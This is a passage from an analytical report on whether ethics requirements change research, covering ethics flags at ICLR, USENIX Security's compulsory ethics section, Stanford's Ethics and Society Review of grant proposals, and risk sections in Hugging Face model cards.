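The authors also had little reason to think that ethical concerns had kept their papers from being accepted. In most of the 25 cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the concern, and the others wrote about technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, while reviewers who hadn't flagged it gave it a 4 or 5. It would have made sense for authors who wanted a better result next time to address the technical criticisms first. In several replies, the authors treated the ethical concern as a disagreement about their discipline's conventions.

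Nishi and colleagues invited 25 researchers to an interview, and three accepted. To avoid suggesting an answer, they asked in the invitation what differed between the two versions. One participant had mostly added tables and metrics, and thought reviews served "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip".

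The remaining participant, P2, called peer review "really about an editorial process" and said that computer science reviewers had fixated on one aspect of the work. The authors cut the disputed material and rewrote the introduction for computer scientists. But they also recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation, which is hard to describe as editing. The study doesn't establish whether the ethical concern prompted the new annotation. P2's case shows why authors' general opinions of peer review are a poor guide to what they did in response to it.

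ICLR's organisers would partly agree with the participant who saw review as a filter. In explaining its submission policies for 2027, ICLR lists four purposes of peer review, and steering research away from harm isn't one of them. The most important purpose is to help researchers "separate signal from noise", and another is to improve the quality of the work.

### Why 17% may be too low

The researchers didn't find later versions of 1,411 of the 1,857 papers, or 76%. Some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag, which would be the largest effect. The search also ranked candidates by how closely their titles and abstracts resembled the originals, so it was more likely to miss papers that had changed substantially, such as those rebuilt around a new dataset.

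Rejected papers are also hard to trace in studies of journals. Casnici, Grimaldo and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, could trace only 40% of 456 papers that a social simulation journal had rejected. They thought the rest had probably never appeared, had appeared somewhere obscure, or had changed too much to recognise.

Papers from 2026 account for 44% of all the flags, and ICLR announced its decisions for that year on 22 January. Authors who resubmitted to NeurIPS in early May had about fifteen weeks, enough to rewrite a discussion but rarely enough to collect new data with proper consent. ICLR also allows authors to post preprints before and during review. A preprint posted before the authors saw their reviews and never updated would show no response to them, and the study doesn't explain how it treated such versions.

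The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. This group includes the authors most likely to have made changes under pressure, such as those who won reviewers over by revising their work or had to satisfy the Ethics Committee. The study therefore tests whether a flag still has an effect once reviewers no longer have power over the paper, not the full effect of ethics review.

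Leaving the research alone is sometimes the right response to a flag. By Bengio and colleagues' figures, neither reviewer found an ethical issue in about 35% of the flagged papers that had two ethics reviews at NeurIPS 2021. Mistaken flags are also a problem at language processing conferences. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* tell reviewers that a substantial number of papers are flagged incorrectly because a section is missing or the checklist is incomplete, which an author can fix completely by adding text. Even where the concern was real, NeurIPS ethics reviewers in many cases asked only for more discussion, so some of the 153 reframed papers may include everything the reviewer wanted.

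### Why 17% may be too high

A changed method isn't necessarily a response to the flag, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge. Technical reviewers also ask for more evaluation and better checks on data, and they outnumbered the reviewers who raised ethics. Some apparent changes may also be old practices that authors hadn't mentioned before. If a reviewer asks about consent and the next version describes a consent procedure, the procedure may have been in place all along. The researchers picked six such cases for closer reading, but they don't say how many of the 76 they could rule out.

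Sorting errors could make the figure too high or too low. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their judgements consistent, but the paper does not report how often they agreed. Reframing can be hard to distinguish from a changed method, for instance when authors add a small safety test and a paragraph about it. The next table shows how much the result depends on such assumptions.

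| Assumption | Papers with substantive changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The published figures are right | 76 of 446 | 17% |
| Half of the 76 would have changed without the flag | 38 of 446 | 9% |
| Coders missed 30 substantive changes | 106 of 446 | 24% |
| 35% of the flags were mistaken, none of them among the 76 | 76 of 290 | 26% |
| None of the untraced papers changed | 76 of 1,857 | 4% |
| All the untraced papers changed, or authors dropped them because of the flag | 1,487 of 1,857 | 80% |

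The last two rows are implausible extremes, but the data don't rule out the values between them. The study's firmest result covers only rejected papers that reappeared in recognisable form. About half of these showed no visible response to the ethical concern, and substantive changes were uncommon.

### The missing comparison

Even if the 17% were measured perfectly, it would be hard to interpret without a comparison group. Authors may ignore ethical criticism in particular, or most advice from a conference that rejected their paper.

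Medical journals provide some evidence for the second explanation. *The effect of peer review on the improvement of rejected manuscripts* (2021) followed 250 papers that an orthopaedic journal had rejected, 200 of which later appeared elsewhere. Their authors had addressed only 34% of the reviewers' 609 substantive suggestions, and were most likely to follow those about the title and abstract. At ICLR, 51% of the traced papers showed some response to the ethical concern, counting reframing. The two studies measure different things, but comparing them gives no sign that authors respond less to ethical concerns than to other criticism.

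Other estimates of how often authors act on reviews vary widely with the method of counting. Casnici and colleagues cite a dermatology study in which 82% of authors adopted at least one suggestion, and a chemistry study in which 94% of 1,021 rejected papers appeared elsewhere more or less unchanged. The best comparison for ICLR would therefore be how often the same authors, responding to the same reviews, changed a method after a technical objection that called for a similar amount of work.

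Finding out how many of the 76 changes would have happened anyway would require similar papers that nobody flagged. Reviewers are inconsistent enough that such papers should be common. Bengio and colleagues report that when two independent committees at NeurIPS reviewed the same 882 papers, one flagged 23 and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. Whether a paper gets a flag thus depends heavily on who reviews it, so many unflagged papers should closely resemble flagged ones. ICLR publishes both kinds, so they could be compared. If 12% of the unflagged papers had also gained consent procedures or safety evaluations, most of the 17% among flagged papers would have little to do with flags.

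### Carrying a flag to the next conference

Nishi and colleagues mainly recommend requiring authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit a paper. Authors would name the type of concern and state whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. The new conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to assess the issue. The other reviewers and the area chair would not see the earlier review, its scores or the name of the earlier conference. An objection would stay with the paper, somewhat as it does with a draft at the IETF, but the new conference could dismiss it.

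Some conferences have tried broader disclosure rules. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors resubmitting a rejected paper to declare what they had changed, and IJCAI, a general AI conference, made authors put the full earlier reviews at the front of the submission. ICFP, a programming conference, let authors choose whether to upload old reviews and dropped the option because nobody had used it, so disclosure would probably have to be compulsory.

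Authors' reluctance is understandable. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020), which describes these rules, also reports a randomised trial with 133 novice reviewers and 19 papers. Reviewers who learned that a similar conference had rejected a paper scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than those who didn't. Most participants were graduate students, so experienced reviewers might be less affected, but junior researchers make up a large part of the reviewing pool.

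Many researchers worry about bias against resubmitted papers. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, surveyed 2,385 people involved in machine learning conferences about fully open review, in which rejected papers and their reviews become public. About 42% ranked this bias as the effect that mattered most, and 28% of authors said they sometimes avoid conferences such as ICLR that publish rejected papers. Some said they had substantially revised a paper and still received a word-for-word copy of an old review.

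Confidential disclosure would avoid most of this, since the people scoring the paper wouldn't know its history. They might still guess it if an ethics reviewer were assigned to a paper that none of them had flagged. A conference could prevent that by also sending some papers to ethics reviewers at random. Confidentiality is weaker for papers from ICLR, where anyone can look up a rejected submission and its reviews, but that openness would let organisers check whether authors had disclosed an ICLR flag. For most papers rejected by NeurIPS, organisers would have to rely on the authors' honesty or get access to NeurIPS's records.

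Mistaken flags are a more serious problem for the proposal. If a third of flags are groundless, many authors would have to defend themselves again over an error, so the scheme would need a way to close a flag permanently once a specialist had found nothing wrong. Disclosure is also one more compulsory text. Unless the ethics reviewer has the time and authority to follow up, an author could write "disputed" and change nothing, just as authors already fill in checklists without changing their work.

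There would be little time for ethics review. *NeurIPS 2021* assigned two ethics reviewers to each flagged paper and four or five papers to each reviewer. At that rate, the 1,100 papers flagged at ICLR in 2026 would need almost 500 ethics reviewers, not counting papers flagged at other conferences. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) warns that reviewing flagged papers in more detail could delay decisions, and that ordinary reviewers may be unqualified or unwilling to do it instead.

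Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to match reviewers more closely to a paper's subject, because authors dismiss critics who seem to have misunderstood the work. Better matching might have helped with P2, who accepted several concerns as "fair points" but thought the reviewers had missed the larger picture. Because matching wouldn't give a team time to collect its data again, Nishi and colleagues also propose that authors submit their plans for ethics review before they submit the full paper.

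## The compulsory ethics section at USENIX Security

USENIX Security, one of the four leading conferences on computer security, required an ethics section in every paper for its 2025 conference and enforced the rule by desk rejection. NeurIPS had promised in 2020 not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement. If authors had neglected earlier requirements because they faced no penalty, this one should have worked better. Most authors soon complied, but there is no direct evidence that the rule changed their research. The organisers have made the section optional again for 2027.

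### Why security researchers wanted a rule

Security researchers often experiment on systems that other people are using, so a study can do harm long before publication. In one notorious case, researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed code to Linux, the open-source operating system. They didn't ask the developers for consent, and they didn't realize at first that they were doing research on people. IEEE S&P, another of the four conferences, accepted the paper for 2021, but the researchers withdrew it after the Linux community objected.

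Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, traced how the four conferences came to regulate ethics by analysing 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms and interviewing 20 researchers. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in its 2013 call, in a single sentence. In 2022, USENIX Security and IEEE S&P became the first of the four to set up ethics committees. Nine interviewees connected the growing concern about ethics with the Linux paper, though a senior researcher thought the paper was only "a catalyst".

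Like the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, these committees examine flagged papers and advise the programme chairs, and they can ask the authors questions. In 2025 USENIX Security also brought in philosophers and paired them with technical members. But some interviewees worried that reviewers focused on technical matters would fail to flag ethical problems. A compulsory section gives every reviewer at least some discussion of ethics to read.

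Hantke and colleagues searched papers from 2000 to 2024 for terms such as "review board" and "ethical concerns" to see how often authors already wrote about ethics. These terms were largely absent until the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22.3% of papers at the four conferences and in 28.3% at USENIX Security, the highest share of the four. One passing mention was enough for a paper to count, and some of the growth may come from the increasing number of studies with human participants, which often need ethics approval. Still, more than 70% of USENIX Security papers contained none of the terms in the year before the rule, so most authors would have to write something new.

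### What authors had to write

USENIX, the association that runs the conference, required authors to discuss ethics "even if, a priori, they do not think" the section applied to them. An interviewee explained that the papers with the worst ethical problems "are the ones that don't realize that ethics is applicable". This is a good argument against an optional section, because those authors would leave it out. But even in a compulsory section, researchers who don't see that they are experimenting on people can sincerely write that their study raises no ethical concerns.

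Authors had to discuss harm from both the research and its publication, and to argue that doing and publishing the research were both ethical. USENIX accepted short discussions where little was at stake, and allowed an extra page for ethics and for a statement on sharing code and data. On the submission form, authors had to attest that they had read the guidance, believed the research was ethical, and had included a clearly marked ethics section. They had to think about ethics, but they didn't have to follow USENIX's guidelines exactly.

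USENIX openly hoped for substantive changes. It told authors that the right decision is sometimes "not to do a project or to change how a project is done", and advised them to read the guidelines before starting their research. It acknowledged that some projects had begun before the rule existed. This must have been true of nearly all papers in the first cycle, which were due on 4 September 2024.

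### What the 20% rejection rate covers

According to Hantke and colleagues, the rule surprised many authors and led to a rejection rate of over 20% in the first of the year's two submission cycles, "primarily due to missing ethics sections". This figure evidently refers to desk rejections for breaking the submission rules, which the chairs call administrative rejections. The overall rejection rate is far higher, since the conference accepts only about one paper in six.

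Doupé (2025) quotes the programme chairs' figures in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*. The chairs administratively rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%), 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. These totals cover every kind of violation, such as exceeding the page limit or revealing authors' names, so the 20% is only an upper limit on the share rejected for missing ethics sections. If "primarily" means more than half, at least 123 papers in the first cycle were rejected for that reason.

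The same figures show that authors adapted quickly. If 245 papers were more than 20% of the first cycle, that cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions. The second must then have had more than 1,160, so the rate of administrative rejection more than halved within five months, to about 9% or less. News of the rejections probably spread, but clearer instructions may also have helped. In August 2024, USENIX (2024) had summarised the change as an "Extra page to discuss ethics considerations", which a hurried author could easily read as optional. A later version added "mandatory", and the instructions for the second cycle specified the section's exact title and position.

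The first cycle also casts doubt on the idea that authors comply because they fear rejection. About 9% of NeurIPS submissions lacked an impact statement in 2020, when omitting it carried little risk. At USENIX Security, probably more than 10% of submissions lacked an ethics section, even though omitting it could get a paper rejected. The threat of rejection can't have influenced authors who didn't know about the rule, so many of the papers rejected for breaking it probably came from people who hadn't read the instructions closely, and whose research may have been ethical.

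Reviewers and the ethics committee still had to judge what authors had written, because a check for a missing section doesn't assess its content. The same is true of the IETF's submission software, which looks for a security heading.

### What researchers thought of it

Hantke and colleagues interviewed ten senior researchers, nearly all of whom had chaired a conference or an ethics committee, and ten junior ones, mostly doctoral students. More than half of the 20 said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One said of the 2025 conference, "I thought more about ethics than I did for any other conference", and has since treated the exercise as a starting point for new papers. This researcher's account is the study's best evidence that the rule could affect more than the paper being submitted.

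The study provides evidence only about researchers' thinking. It didn't compare anyone's research before and after the rule, so we don't know whether the people who reflected then chose a different method, ran a smaller experiment or dropped a project. The interviewees may also have been unusually interested in ethics, since they agreed to an interview about it, and some may have wanted to make a good impression. Hantke and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn against treating their counts as the views of the whole field.

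Many researchers resented the rule. A programme chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the desk rejections. Six interviewees thought that some work, such as cryptography or the analysis of code on a researcher's own computer, didn't need an in-depth discussion of ethics. Others said that such papers needed only a short explanation of why ethics wasn't an issue. Two participants doubted that the benefits justified the burden, because few submissions had raised serious concerns.

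### Copied and machine-written sections

Two junior interviewees admitted to putting minimal effort into the section, either copying text from other papers or having a language model write it. One described the result as "basically just" repeating the same words. We can infer very little about how common this is from two people in 20, especially since others may not have wanted to admit it. One senior researcher thought vague sections were a transitional problem that reviewers' comments could correct. Another compared strict enforcement to complex password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones.

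Language models make these sections harder to judge. Copied text, such as ICML's ready-made statement, can be found by searching for duplicates, but a model can word the same generic points differently in every paper. It can also list harms specific to a paper it is given, so a section may reach level 2 even if the authors never thought about those harms. Specific wording is therefore no longer reasonable evidence that someone considered the risks.

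Language models could also help authors who use them early. A theorist in the study couldn't fit their work into the conference's ethical categories and turned to related papers and language models for advice. If a model points out an overlooked affected group before an experiment starts, the researchers can still change the plan, but asking it to write the section on the day of the deadline can only change the text. Readers of the finished paper usually couldn't tell whether the model had influenced the plan or only the text.

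USENIX's rules for 2027 permit AI tools and hold authors responsible for reviewing their output. An AI-written ethics section is therefore acceptable if the authors have checked it.

### A stricter rule, then an optional one

The organisers made the rule more demanding for the 2026 conference. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2025) required authors to put the ethics discussion in a separate appendix and base it on an analysis of stakeholders, meaning everyone the research might affect. The organisers then withdrew the requirement for 2027 in USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026).

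| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics discussion | Required | Required | Strongly encouraged |
| Place | Main text or a shared extra page | Separate appendix of up to one page | Appendix |
| Expected content | An argument that the research and its publication were ethical | Stakeholder analysis, or a justified alternative | Ethical considerations and implications |
| If it is missing | Possible desk rejection | Possible desk rejection | Authors may have to provide more information |
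| If it is inadequate | Possible rejection after review | Possible desk rejection | Authors may have to provide more information |
| Statement on sharing code and data | Required | Required | Required |

For 2026, USENIX asked authors to identify the stakeholders, including companies, society and the research team. Authors had to explain how the research and its publication might affect each one, what they had done to reduce any harm, and what harm remained. They also had to justify both doing the research and publishing it. For example, a team that tests a live web service should consider the provider, which pays for the extra computing, and the other users, whose service might fail. The team could reduce both risks by running a smaller test.

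This format is more demanding than a NeurIPS impact statement because it asks what the authors did as well as what might happen. Under USENIX's rules, authors couldn't rely on an ethics board's approval alone or assume that a method was acceptable because earlier researchers had used it. They also weren't supposed to choose a conclusion and then look for an argument to support it. But the chairs could desk-reject a paper because its appendix had the wrong name, so a formatting mistake could bring the same penalty as carelessness about people.

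*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, which appeared in August 2025, the month of the first deadline under the new rule, suggests that security papers may neglect ethics because their authors aren't aware of the implications. If so, training and good examples should help more than desk rejection. This fits the interviewees' preferences, since educational material on particular research methods was among the proposals they supported most strongly.

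One of the 2026 guidelines directly concerned researchers' conduct. USENIX expected researchers who find a security flaw to immediately tell whoever can fix it. It warned that it might reject a paper if the authors had not done so before submitting and had no convincing reason for the delay. An author who had kept a flaw secret couldn't satisfy this guideline by writing a better appendix. Unlike most ethical failures, a missing disclosure is fairly easy to correct late. Interviewees told Hantke and colleagues that authors can often fix it during the rebuttal period, whereas they can't undo the mistreatment of participants.

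When USENIX withdrew the requirement, it wrote that it expected most papers to use established approaches and need only "limited ethical analysis". It wanted authors and reviewers to save their effort for new or substantial risks. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission, and the conference can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it depends on someone recognising which papers are risky. Hantke and colleagues, whose paper appeared four months after the change, recommended keeping the section compulsory with clearly defined exceptions. Authors would answer four short questions about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed, and could then certify that they didn't need a full discussion. That would take only a few minutes for a low-risk paper and still make everyone consider the ethics of their work. But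 authors could answer these questions carelessly, as they do with other checklists.

### How to find out whether it worked

No one appears to have published a count of how many sections from 2025 or 2026 were specific or thorough. Such a count is feasible because USENIX required the section in the final version of accepted papers too. Independent readers could record whether each section identifies an affected group particular to the study and describes a step the authors took. They should include earlier papers for comparison, since some authors wrote good ethics sections before they had to.

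The withdrawal of the ethics requirement makes a better test possible. The statement on code and data is still compulsory in 2027, so if nearly all papers still include it but few include an ethics section, most authors were writing about ethics only because of the rule. Final papers from the first cycle aren't due until January 2027.

Disclosure dates could show whether conduct changed. When researchers report a flaw, the manufacturer often publishes a dated notice, which doesn't depend on what the researchers later write about themselves. Someone could measure how long before submission authors reported flaws in 2024, 2025 and 2027, and compare the trend with that at the other three conferences, none of which had a compulsory section for every paper in 2025. Those conferences would serve as a control group, which the NeurIPS rule never had, though an imperfect one, because the same people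 submit to all four and carry rejected papers, with their ethics sections, from one to the next.

Even a good result on disclosure would be weak evidence about experiments that authors finish before anyone else sees them, as happened with the Linux study. Three junior interviewees wanted to consult an ethics committee while still planning their work, but at least four senior ones thought the committees lacked the capacity. Two senior researchers recalled that authors could once ask for such advice, but that the service closed because few people used it. One reason they gave for the low use was that authors whose work most needs a committee's attention may not have thought much about ethics beforehand.

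## Ethics statements required before funding at Stanford

Some security researchers wanted to consult an ethics committee while planning their work. Since 2020, Stanford University has required a similar consultation for certain AI grants. Applicants write a statement about the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel responds, and the funder releases the money only when the process is complete.

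Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) covers risks that ordinary ethics review leaves out. American institutional review boards protect the people who take part in a study, and under federal rules they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying its results. Much AI research involves no participants, so these boards often don't review it. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, co-founder Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist, traces the idea for the ESR to an email from the philosopher Debra Satz about this gap. He reasoned that researchers who never need a review board's approval still need funding.

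### What applicants write and who reads it

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) provides the funding. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, instructions from an early grant cycle, suggests that applicants describe each risk, state a principle for their field, and commit to a design that follows it. For example, if employers might use a new sensing method to monitor their staff, the principle could be to give control to the people being sensed, and the design could keep all the data on the user's own device.

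The organisers began to insist on mitigation after reading early statements in which researchers named a risk and then argued it was unlikely. ESR applicants have to say what their project will do about a harm, which NeurIPS did not require of its authors.

HAI first judges proposals on academic merit and sends only those it wants to fund to the ethics panel. At least two panellists read and comment on each proposal, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying ones. Some proposals then pass, while the teams behind others must reply to the panel and may have to revise their plans. The panel can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision. Researchers who dislike the process can look for money elsewhere.

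### The first 41 proposals

In its first year, the panel reviewed proposals for six large grants and 35 smaller "seed" grants, according to *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021). It asked all six large teams and ten of the seed teams (29%) to go through further rounds of review, and eventually supported all 41 proposals. The table shows how many of the 35 seed proposals raised each of the most common issues, and how often the panel added an issue that the applicants had missed.

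| Issue | Raised by applicants | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for a review board, such as participants' consent | 14 | 6 |
| Leaving affected people out of the design process | 13 | 8 |
| Deliberate misuse | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society, such as lost jobs | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The second row is similar to the case of the British nanoscientists who wrote mostly about laboratory safety when a funder asked about risks. One Stanford team developing wearable robots covered the dangers to its research participants very well but overlooked privacy problems that could arise when people wore the robots in everyday life.

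At Stanford, however, panellists responded to applicants, raising new risks on 26 of the 35 proposals. They offered specific ways to reduce a risk on only six proposals and suggested a collaborator on two.

### What the panel got researchers to change

The largest reported change was in an engineering project on buildings and well-being. After a "pretty strong reaction" from the panel, the team considered making privacy its main research question. It would study how to build such a system with strong privacy protections, with buildings as one application. This would be a level 4 change, deeper than an ethics reviewer could expect from a finished paper. Bernstein and colleagues count it as a changed research question, but the researcher they quote said only that the team "might" make the switch and didn't have answers yet.

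Another team planned an AI tutor for schools. The panel worried that schools would use it to replace teachers, and that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would concentrate on those least likely to drop out. The team committed to designing the tutor for classrooms with a teacher present and testing it with diverse groups of students. It said the reward problem was already one of its research questions, and promised to consult experts on educational equity.

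The panel accepted much less from a team developing workplace stress sensors. It had asked which design features would stop employers or governments from misusing the technology. The team's reply covered protecting the study's data but not what would happen after someone commercialised the sensors. The team eventually promised to explain the design's privacy protections, and why they matter, in all its papers. That might influence other developers, but it is closer to reframing the work than to redesigning it.

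### How much the 58% shows

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the seed grant researchers and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Of all respondents, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, compared with 67% of those who had gone through further rounds. The paper gives no separate figure for the others, but the published percentages fit a total of 26 respondents, 15 of whom reported an influence, so the share among those without further rounds must have been roughly 55%.

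The samples are very small. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* version, *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the overall figure. The 67% probably represents four people out of six or six out of nine, so one different answer could remove most of the gap between the two groups.

The 55% is interesting because those researchers had done little more than write a statement and read some comments. One interviewee described a team spending two hours thinking of "bad ways of using this technology" to avoid embarrassing themselves in front of the panel. That is only slightly longer than most surveyed NeurIPS authors spent on their statements, but the Stanford team could still change its plans. But the survey can't separate the effect of writing the statement from the effect of the comments, because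 panellists raised new risks on 18 of the 25 proposals that passed without further rounds.

The interviews suggest a lower figure for definite changes. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete part of the project that they had changed. Six were too early in their projects to point to a change but expected the process to influence their work. Five didn't think it had changed anything. The remaining researcher said the panel's concerns about data collection could have led to changes, but the team had already finished collecting data.

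Four in 16 is probably a better guide than 58%, because a researcher could call a project "influenced" after one useful conversation. Nishi and colleagues found substantive changes in 17% of traced ICLR papers, but they compared documents instead of asking authors, so their figure is not comparable with either of these.

All the evidence comes from one university, without a control group or a record of the researchers' earlier views. Some had chosen to apply to HAI because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive. They were also assessing a process that had controlled their funding, in a study run by the people who designed it. Bernstein and colleagues took sensible precautions, such as using interviewers from outside the panel and keeping a co-author who supervised some participants away from the data. Researchers who hoped for another grant still had a reason to respond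 favorably. Every respondent was willing to go through the ESR again, though 37% of those without further rounds would do so only if required. One interviewee who had been through several rounds said the last one felt "a little bit like busy work" that would not change the design.

Comparing the original proposals with the resulting papers would be more convincing, but Stanford's later accounts don't include such a comparison or a new survey. In a submission to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million. Bias had come up in 80% of HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. These figures show what applicants and panellists discussed, but not how many designs changed.

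### When researchers think about consequences

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists from ten North American institutions, all of whom did applied research that had led, or could lead, to systems for the public. All 20 thought that researchers should consider unintended consequences throughout a project, but they did so only when a grant application, review board or conference required it, or after something had gone wrong. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on this, and four said they spent none.

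They gave several reasons. Many didn't know how to go about it, and the pressure to publish left little time. Some thought their good intentions made harm unlikely. Others mistakenly relied on institutional review boards to warn them. None reported using existing aids such as the Envisioning Cards or the Tarot Cards of Tech, which prompt designers to think about a product's effects.

A sample of 20 can't show how common these habits are, but the interviews support requiring researchers to write something, since few seem to start without being asked. They also suggest that conferences ask too late. One doctoral student said that a conference's ethics statement might make researchers think about consequences "when they are writing" but not "when they are designing studies".

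The researchers did respond when they learned of a problem. Eighteen had seen their own work have unintended consequences, and 13 described how this affected later decisions. Some adjusted a project, and three dropped a project or an idea. In one of those three cases, a student's adviser had rejected an idea because of its possible harmful uses. The ESR is meant to provide this kind of early intervention for everyone.

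### Cheap changes and uncertain risks

The main argument for requiring statements early is that projects are easier to change then. A grant applicant can still change the design by rewriting part of the proposal, while most conference authors write their risk sections when the data and experiments are already finished.

The main objection is that researchers know least about a project's consequences when it is easiest to change. Do and colleagues interviewed a language researcher who called it "extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong" before seeing a system in use. The researcher's team had released a demonstration and expected few people to try it. The public sent it more than a million inputs that exposed its weaknesses, and the team spent nights fixing it and answering critics. The team might have warned in an early statement that people would try to break the system, but it could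 hardly have listed the ways they would succeed.

This objection is more serious for some risks than for others. A team can usually tell from its own plan whether a dataset will leave out poor people or some countries, and correcting this later is expensive. This kind of issue was also the most common in the first year's statements. Applicants must also consider what strangers will do with a technology years after its release, which is much harder to predict. Early review is therefore most convincing for decisions about data, participants and testing, and least convincing for misuse that depends on later products or events.

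Better prompts may help with some of the harder risks. First-year applicants had asked for more guidance, so the organisers added common risks and example solutions to the instructions. Stanford HAI describes a team developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. From the examples, the researchers realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They committed to monitoring its use, and the panel pressed them to do more. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, the researchers decided that existing guidance was inadequate and returned to the ESR, which began to develop its own framework for misuse in biomedicine. This case is promising, but testing the prompts would require giving the examples to a random half of applicants and comparing the designs they proposed. Evaluators should also check for copying, since one interviewee warned that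 more structure could make the statements "template-y".

Another answer is to review the ethics again once the research is under way. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that approval beforehand is insufficient and has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and they propose reviewing research afterwards as well. Bernstein and colleagues were planning to ask for updates in each grant's annual report, so the panel could learn about new risks and check whether researchers had kept their promises.

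### Growth and enforcement

The review was still part of HAI's call for seed grants in 2025, after the pilot had ended. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* required a one-page ESR statement in a three-page proposal. HAI expected to award about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each. It also listed the panel's recommendations among its selection criteria, which gives applicants another reason to take the statement seriously.

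The Stanford Daily reported in June 2023 that some researchers had voluntarily requested a review. In an overview published that month, Stanford University (2023) wrote that other programmes on campus were exploring the process and that several major technology companies were using it as a model. There is no published evaluation of those versions.

Public funders could apply the idea on a much larger scale. Prunkl and colleagues note that criteria like the National Science Foundation's "broader impacts" give applicants little incentive to mention harm. UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) explains that a US law, the CHIPS and Science Act, directs the foundation to include ethical and social considerations in its reviews. Stanford HAI recommended using the existing broader impacts statement to ask about potential harm.

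The main obstacle to expanding the ESR is the number of proposals. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), several of them involved in the ESR, point out in *Looking Beyond the IRB* that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals takes a great deal of expert labour, and they fear that a larger version could become "a perfunctory 'ethics checklist'". Bernstein and colleagues estimated that staff or junior researchers could screen out about half of the proposals as low-risk, but the rest would still need specialists.

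Unlike a section in a finished paper, a statement about future work also lets applicants promise a safeguard and never build it. Waeiss and colleagues report that the European Research Council, which has a similar process, writes researchers' commitments into the grant agreement for projects with complex ethical issues. HAI's 2026 call requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but doesn't mention the commitments in the ESR statement.

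## Risk sections in model cards and system cards

Stanford's applicants write about harm before a project starts, while companies that release AI models usually publish their account of the risks after they finish training a model but before they decide who can use it. Even a risk section written this late could affect that decision.

A model card is a short document that developers publish with a model to describe its training, intended uses and limitations. A system card reports on a developer's tests of a model and the risks they revealed, and can run to hundreds of pages. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, encourages model cards and supplies a template, but no reviewer has to approve them. The companies with the most capable models publish system cards under their own policies, and the law now requires some of the contents.

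### Model cards on Hugging Face

In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined almost 75,000 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 43% had a card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. The researchers searched the 32,111 cards for keywords and found a section on training in 74.3%, one on limitations in 17.4% and one on environmental impact in 2.0%.

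Even the 2.0% overstates how many developers had thought about the environment, because model-building software wrote about 85% of those sections automatically. Without the automatic sections, the share falls to 0.3%. The automatic text is still useful, since it comes from tools that track a model's carbon emissions, which few developers would have worked out themselves.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. In the first batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 47%. In the second batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group.

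The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. That isn't very convincing, because the holiday also fell within three weeks of the other batch's new cards, and the comparison models went through it too. The experiment is some evidence that documentation attracts users. It doesn't test whether writing a card changes a model, because an outsider wrote these cards after the developers had released their models.

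By July 2024, about 64,000 of 450,000 model cards had a section related to risk, according to *RiskRAG* (2025). *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares these sections with those in an earlier snapshot. Up to 2022, 8% of 4,546 risk sections contained no risk information. By 2024, about 85% of 64,116 lacked substantive risk information. The number of sections had grown fourteenfold, while the number with substantive information had only slightly more than doubled. The template probably explains much of this, because it includes a risk heading with placeholder text that developers can leave in place.

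The results look better without duplicated text. The catalogue then has 322 cards from the earlier snapshot and 2,672 from the later one, an eightfold increase, but the later count is still only 0.6% of all cards.

| Cards or models examined | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 32,111 cards, 2022 | Limitations section | 17% |
| The 100 most downloaded of these | Limitations section | 39% |
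| About 450,000 cards, 2024 | Any section related to risk | 14% |
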